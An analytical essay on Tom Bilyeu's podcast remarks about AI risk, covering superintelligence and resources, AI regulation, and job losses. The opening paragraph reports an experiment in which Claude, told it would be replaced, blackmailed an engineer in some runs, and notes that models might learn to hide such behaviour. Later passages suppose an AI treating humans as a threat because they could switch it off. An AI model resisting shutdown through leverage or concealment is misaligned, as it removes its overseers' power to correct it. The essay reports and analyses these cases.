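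Yampolskiy and Diamandis also explain the same experiment differently. Anthropic gave its model Claude compromising information about an engineer in a fictional company and told Claude it was about to be replaced. In some runs, Claude resorted to blackmail. Yampolskiy sees this as a survival instinct that developers create by deleting the models that fail. If he is right, more testing might only teach models to hide the behavior. According to Summify, Diamandis cited an Anthropic report that traced the behavior to training data. Better data might fix the problem if that is the cause. Bilyeu could have tested both explanations by asking each guest about the other's.

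In Summify's account, host and guest differ most clearly on implants. Diamandis has an identification chip in his body, while Bilyeu was more cautious, despite talking about a transhumanist future. Bilyeu also recommended Robert Sapolsky's *Determined*, which argues against free will. These accounts suggest that Bilyeu questions optimists more about jobs, unrest and purpose than about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. That conclusion is tentative, because a summary can easily leave out a sharp follow-up question.

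## What he answers when others ask whether AI will wipe out humanity

In May 2026 the British broadcaster Piers Morgan asked Bilyeu directly about human survival, in Piers Morgan Uncensored's *'Most TERRIFYING Answer I've Had!' Will AI Wipe Out Humans?* Bilyeu joined Morgan in the studio after a 19-minute debate between Roman Yampolskiy and Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and philosopher. The terrifying answer was probably Yampolskiy's, although the full title names Bilyeu. Two minutes before Bilyeu sat down, Morgan asked whether humans would still be here in 2050, and the reply was that people who create a superintelligence won't decide what happens to them.

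A machine-written summary of the episode does not reliably identify who is speaking. It attributes to Bilyeu a complaint that technology has made referees worse at quick decisions. That passage starts at 18:59, one second after Bilyeu joins at 18:58, according to the chapter list from Piers Morgan Uncensored. The first speaker is therefore almost certainly Morgan, introducing his guest. Morgan is also a football fan with strong opinions about video refereeing. From then on only two men were talking, and usually only one of them was answering questions, so most of the later remarks are easier to attribute.

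At about 22 minutes, Bilyeu said he thinks humanity's odds of survival are poor if it has to compete with a superintelligence for resources. But AI might also bring an age of abundance, in which both could have enough and coexist. He stressed how uncertain this is, and the summary contains no probability from him.

Bach had argued that today's AI consists of statistical tools, and that the question is what kind of AI people want to build for their children, which assumes that people will get to choose. But Bilyeu's hope could come true even if nobody controls the superintelligence, as long as it has no reason to take what humans need.

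### Would there be enough for both?

If an AI needs only a fixed amount of a resource such as energy, enough abundance can supply both it and humans, which ends the competition between them. But if the AI can always use more, no supply is large enough.

Many aims have no upper limit. A guest on Clearer Thinking argued that resources and energy are useful for whatever goal a system has. A system that calculates digits of pi can always use another computer. Even a system meant to keep one house warm could go on building backup heaters and guarding them if it aimed to be as certain as possible of success. As in Yampolskiy's example of the cooled planet, people would die "as a side effect", in Nate Soares's words on Clearer Thinking.

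Even enormous abundance could run out quickly. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humanity uses. If AI started at humanity's present energy consumption and doubled its use every two years, it would need nearly all of that sunlight after 26 years. The two-year doubling is only an illustration, but slower doubling would only delay that point.

Bilyeu could reply that the AI would go into space. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a spacefaring AI would lose almost nothing by leaving it to humans. But the AI would still need a reason to give up even that little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Malo Bourgon leads, points out that billionaires don't give a stranger $77 just because they wouldn't miss it. The AI would also have to start on Earth, where the nearest materials are.

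People's treatment of wildlife offers some support for Bilyeu. Rich countries have set aside nature reserves, and forests have grown back in parts of Europe and North America as farming needed less land. Wealth made this affordable, but it happened partly because voters like forests, and the same wealth has paid for clearing habitats that nobody with power cared about.

So Bilyeu's hope holds only if the AI's aims need a limited share of the world's resources, it cares enough about people to leave them theirs, or people can enforce a limit. The first two conditions depend on what developers manage to train into the system, and the third requires control over it. Cheap energy doesn't bring about any of the three. Bourgon said on Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence could bring great abundance if people could properly steer it. He sees abundance as a result of solving the control problem,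 whereas Bilyeu uses it as a reason to think the problem might not arise.

Conflict could also arise without competition for resources. Even an AI that wanted very little might see people as a threat, since they could switch it off or build a rival.

Bilyeu is right that competition with AI would go badly for us and that such competition isn't certain. But his argument needs a reason to expect an AI to have limited or friendly aims, and the summary doesn't include one.

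### Regulation and truth

Morgan also asked whether governments should be more involved in regulating AI. Two worries about people having too much control over AI came up in this half of the interview. One is that a government or company in charge of AI could shape what people believe by deciding what the AI tells them. The other is that China's government could use AI against its own citizens and then to dominate other countries. The summary attributes the warning about China to "the panel", although by then the panel was Morgan and one guest.

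Both worries fit what Bilyeu has argued elsewhere. He had told Wolfe much the same about Chinese dominance. According to Summify, he described modern war on his own show that same month as a way of moving wealth from the public to a select group, and he named a "technical-industrial" complex among those responsible.

The worry about belief is well founded. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots routinely avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

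As a remedy, Bilyeu and Morgan discussed Elon Musk's idea that regulation should require AI to stick to the truth. The summary attributes this to Morgan, but it is more likely Bilyeu's answer, because Morgan had asked the question a minute earlier and Bilyeu had already praised Grok's truth-seeking to Wolfe. The complaint that follows, about Musk's opinions on British politics, is surely Morgan's. Musk has been promoting the idea for years. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reported on his plan weeks after he called for a halt to AI development.

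To enforce a truth rule, an agency would have to decide which of a model's statements are false, and Bilyeu fears that kind of official control over belief. The US already has a mild version of such a rule. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order used diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideology. A president with different politics could keep the same requirement but apply it to a different ideology.

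A narrower rule, covering only honesty, would bar developers from training a model to assert things it internally represents as false. Enforcing it wouldn't take an official list of truths, but it would take a reliable way to find out what a model believes, which nobody has yet. Neither rule would secure control, since a superintelligence could tell the truth about its plans and carry them out anyway.

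Bilyeu admires the principle but apparently not Grok itself. In a discussion of which company had the best model, he preferred Anthropic's and found Grok less sophisticated, according to the summary. A year earlier, he had been using Grok to check ChatGPT's facts.

Within weeks of the interview, the US government took a larger role, though it focused on which models companies could release. Lawfare covered the change in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited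 the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

It should worry Bilyeu that a company that needs officials' goodwill to sell its product has a reason to please them, which could affect what its model tells users about them. In *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), The Information reported that the administration was withholding details of the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what officials ask for. Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI case is known to have involved demands about a model's opinions.

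Still, testing before release is one of the few ways to catch a dangerous model before millions of people can use it. Someone who thinks our odds against a hostile superintelligence are poor should want it. Publishing the standards and the results would address much of the worry about secret influence.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reported in October that Musk had since suggested a different arrangement, with pre-release checks between rival AI labs. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, and no official would have to rule on what is true. But they also have a motive to delay a competitor's launch, and if they all want to release quickly, they may go easy on each other.

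### Who makes the decisions

Both men apparently agreed that people should keep making their own decisions. Their example was a farmer who lets AI run the farm and ends up just carrying out its instructions. They favored using AI as a partner that helps the farmer understand why one choice works better than another.

Competition makes it hard for a farmer to keep relying on independent judgment. If the AI's instructions produce better harvests than the farmer's own decisions, a neighbor who just obeys them can charge less. Bilyeu has been telling business owners since 2023 that those who use AI best will win, and the same reasoning applies to farms. In the race between countries, each side similarly gives up independent judgment to avoid losing.

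Chess gives some idea of how long such a partnership might last. In the summary, Bilyeu says that after Garry Kasparov lost to a computer, no human ever beat one again. That is slightly wrong, since Kasparov lost his match in 1997 and grandmasters still won occasional games against top programs until 2005. For some years, a strong player working with a program could do better than the program alone. Today the human partner adds very little and can introduce mistakes. People still love playing and watching chess, but they wouldn't trust a grandmaster to overrule the computer on the best move.

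Near the end of the interview, Bilyeu based his optimism on human adaptability, which he thinks made humans the dominant species. Adaptability gave humans that advantage because no other animal adapted as fast. A minute earlier, after Morgan laughed about a robot that had botched a Michael Jackson dance, Bilyeu had warned that robots learn from their failures and will improve rapidly. If adaptability determines dominance, the robots' rapid improvement is a reason to worry about them.

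### Jobs and the 900 days

Bilyeu sounded fairly calm about jobs when he spoke with Morgan. According to the summary, he argued that technological revolutions have always created more jobs than they eliminated, and that people would adapt again. He accepted that some work would disappear, such as reading past cases, which law firms pay junior staff to do. Some of the optimism may have come from Morgan putting the standard argument to his guest, because three minutes later they were discussing people who lost their jobs to the internet and "deaths of despair" among men.

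That phrase comes from the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who used it for deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. The internet probably didn't cause the rise in these deaths, because it reached every rich country, but the rise was much worse in the US, where opioids were easy to get and many people without degrees had lost factory work. The broader point is more plausible, since a country can gain jobs overall while many of those who lost theirs never recover.

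In January, Fox presented him as far gloomier. Fox News Radio's *Tom Bilyeu Warns AI Could Crash the Economy in 900 Days* introduced an interview with Will Cain about "his theory that AI will destroy our economy within 900 days". Cain's other story that day was Minnesota governor Tim Walz's threat to deploy the National Guard after an immigration agent shot a woman, which dates the original broadcast to about 8 January 2026.

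Nine hundred days is about two and a half years, so the forecast runs until late June 2028. When FOX News Radio reran the interview on 14 August, it gave the economy two years in the new title but still 900 days in the description. About 680 days were left by then, so the title was nearly right, but counting 900 days from the rerun would put the deadline seven months too late.

The number may have come from Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, who gave a forecast of 1,000 days on the podcast Digital Disruption. A thousand-day count that began in autumn 2025 would have had about 900 days left in January. When Bilyeu interviewed him on Impact Theory, Mostaque said that earlier economic transitions were different because there had never been a "cognition transition", in which AI is better than people at thinking and robots can do more physically.

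The two forecasts can be about different periods, since the economy could crash by 2028 and new kinds of work could appear in the 2030s. But whether the reasons behind them are compatible depends on why the crash happens. If AI displaces people faster than they can retrain, the old pattern could resume once they catch up. If Mostaque is right and machines become better than people at nearly everything, they will also be better at the new jobs. If a machine can do an hour of that new work for $3, employers have little reason to pay a person more, however much of the work there is.

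An economist on Clearer Thinking agreed that capital becomes the limiting factor if AI does the labor. Output could then keep growing as people built more machines, but most of the income would go to the machines' owners. "Crash" is a misleading word for this, since factories would be producing more than ever while many people had no wages to buy the products. The abundance Bilyeu describes has the same problem. If robots work for almost nothing, as he told Wolfe they would, most of the promised new jobs would have to be ones where customers specifically want a human, as in sport.

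So far the economy has weakened but not collapsed. By 5 December 2026, 331 of the 900 days had passed. The report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in November found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 1% of American employment. Possible causes include AI, high interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

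It also found that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Bilyeu's own company has shrunk similarly, by not replacing everyone who leaves. If many firms do the same, the damage will show up first among graduates who can't find a first job, like the junior lawyers he discussed with Morgan, and it could become serious before there are any mass layoffs.
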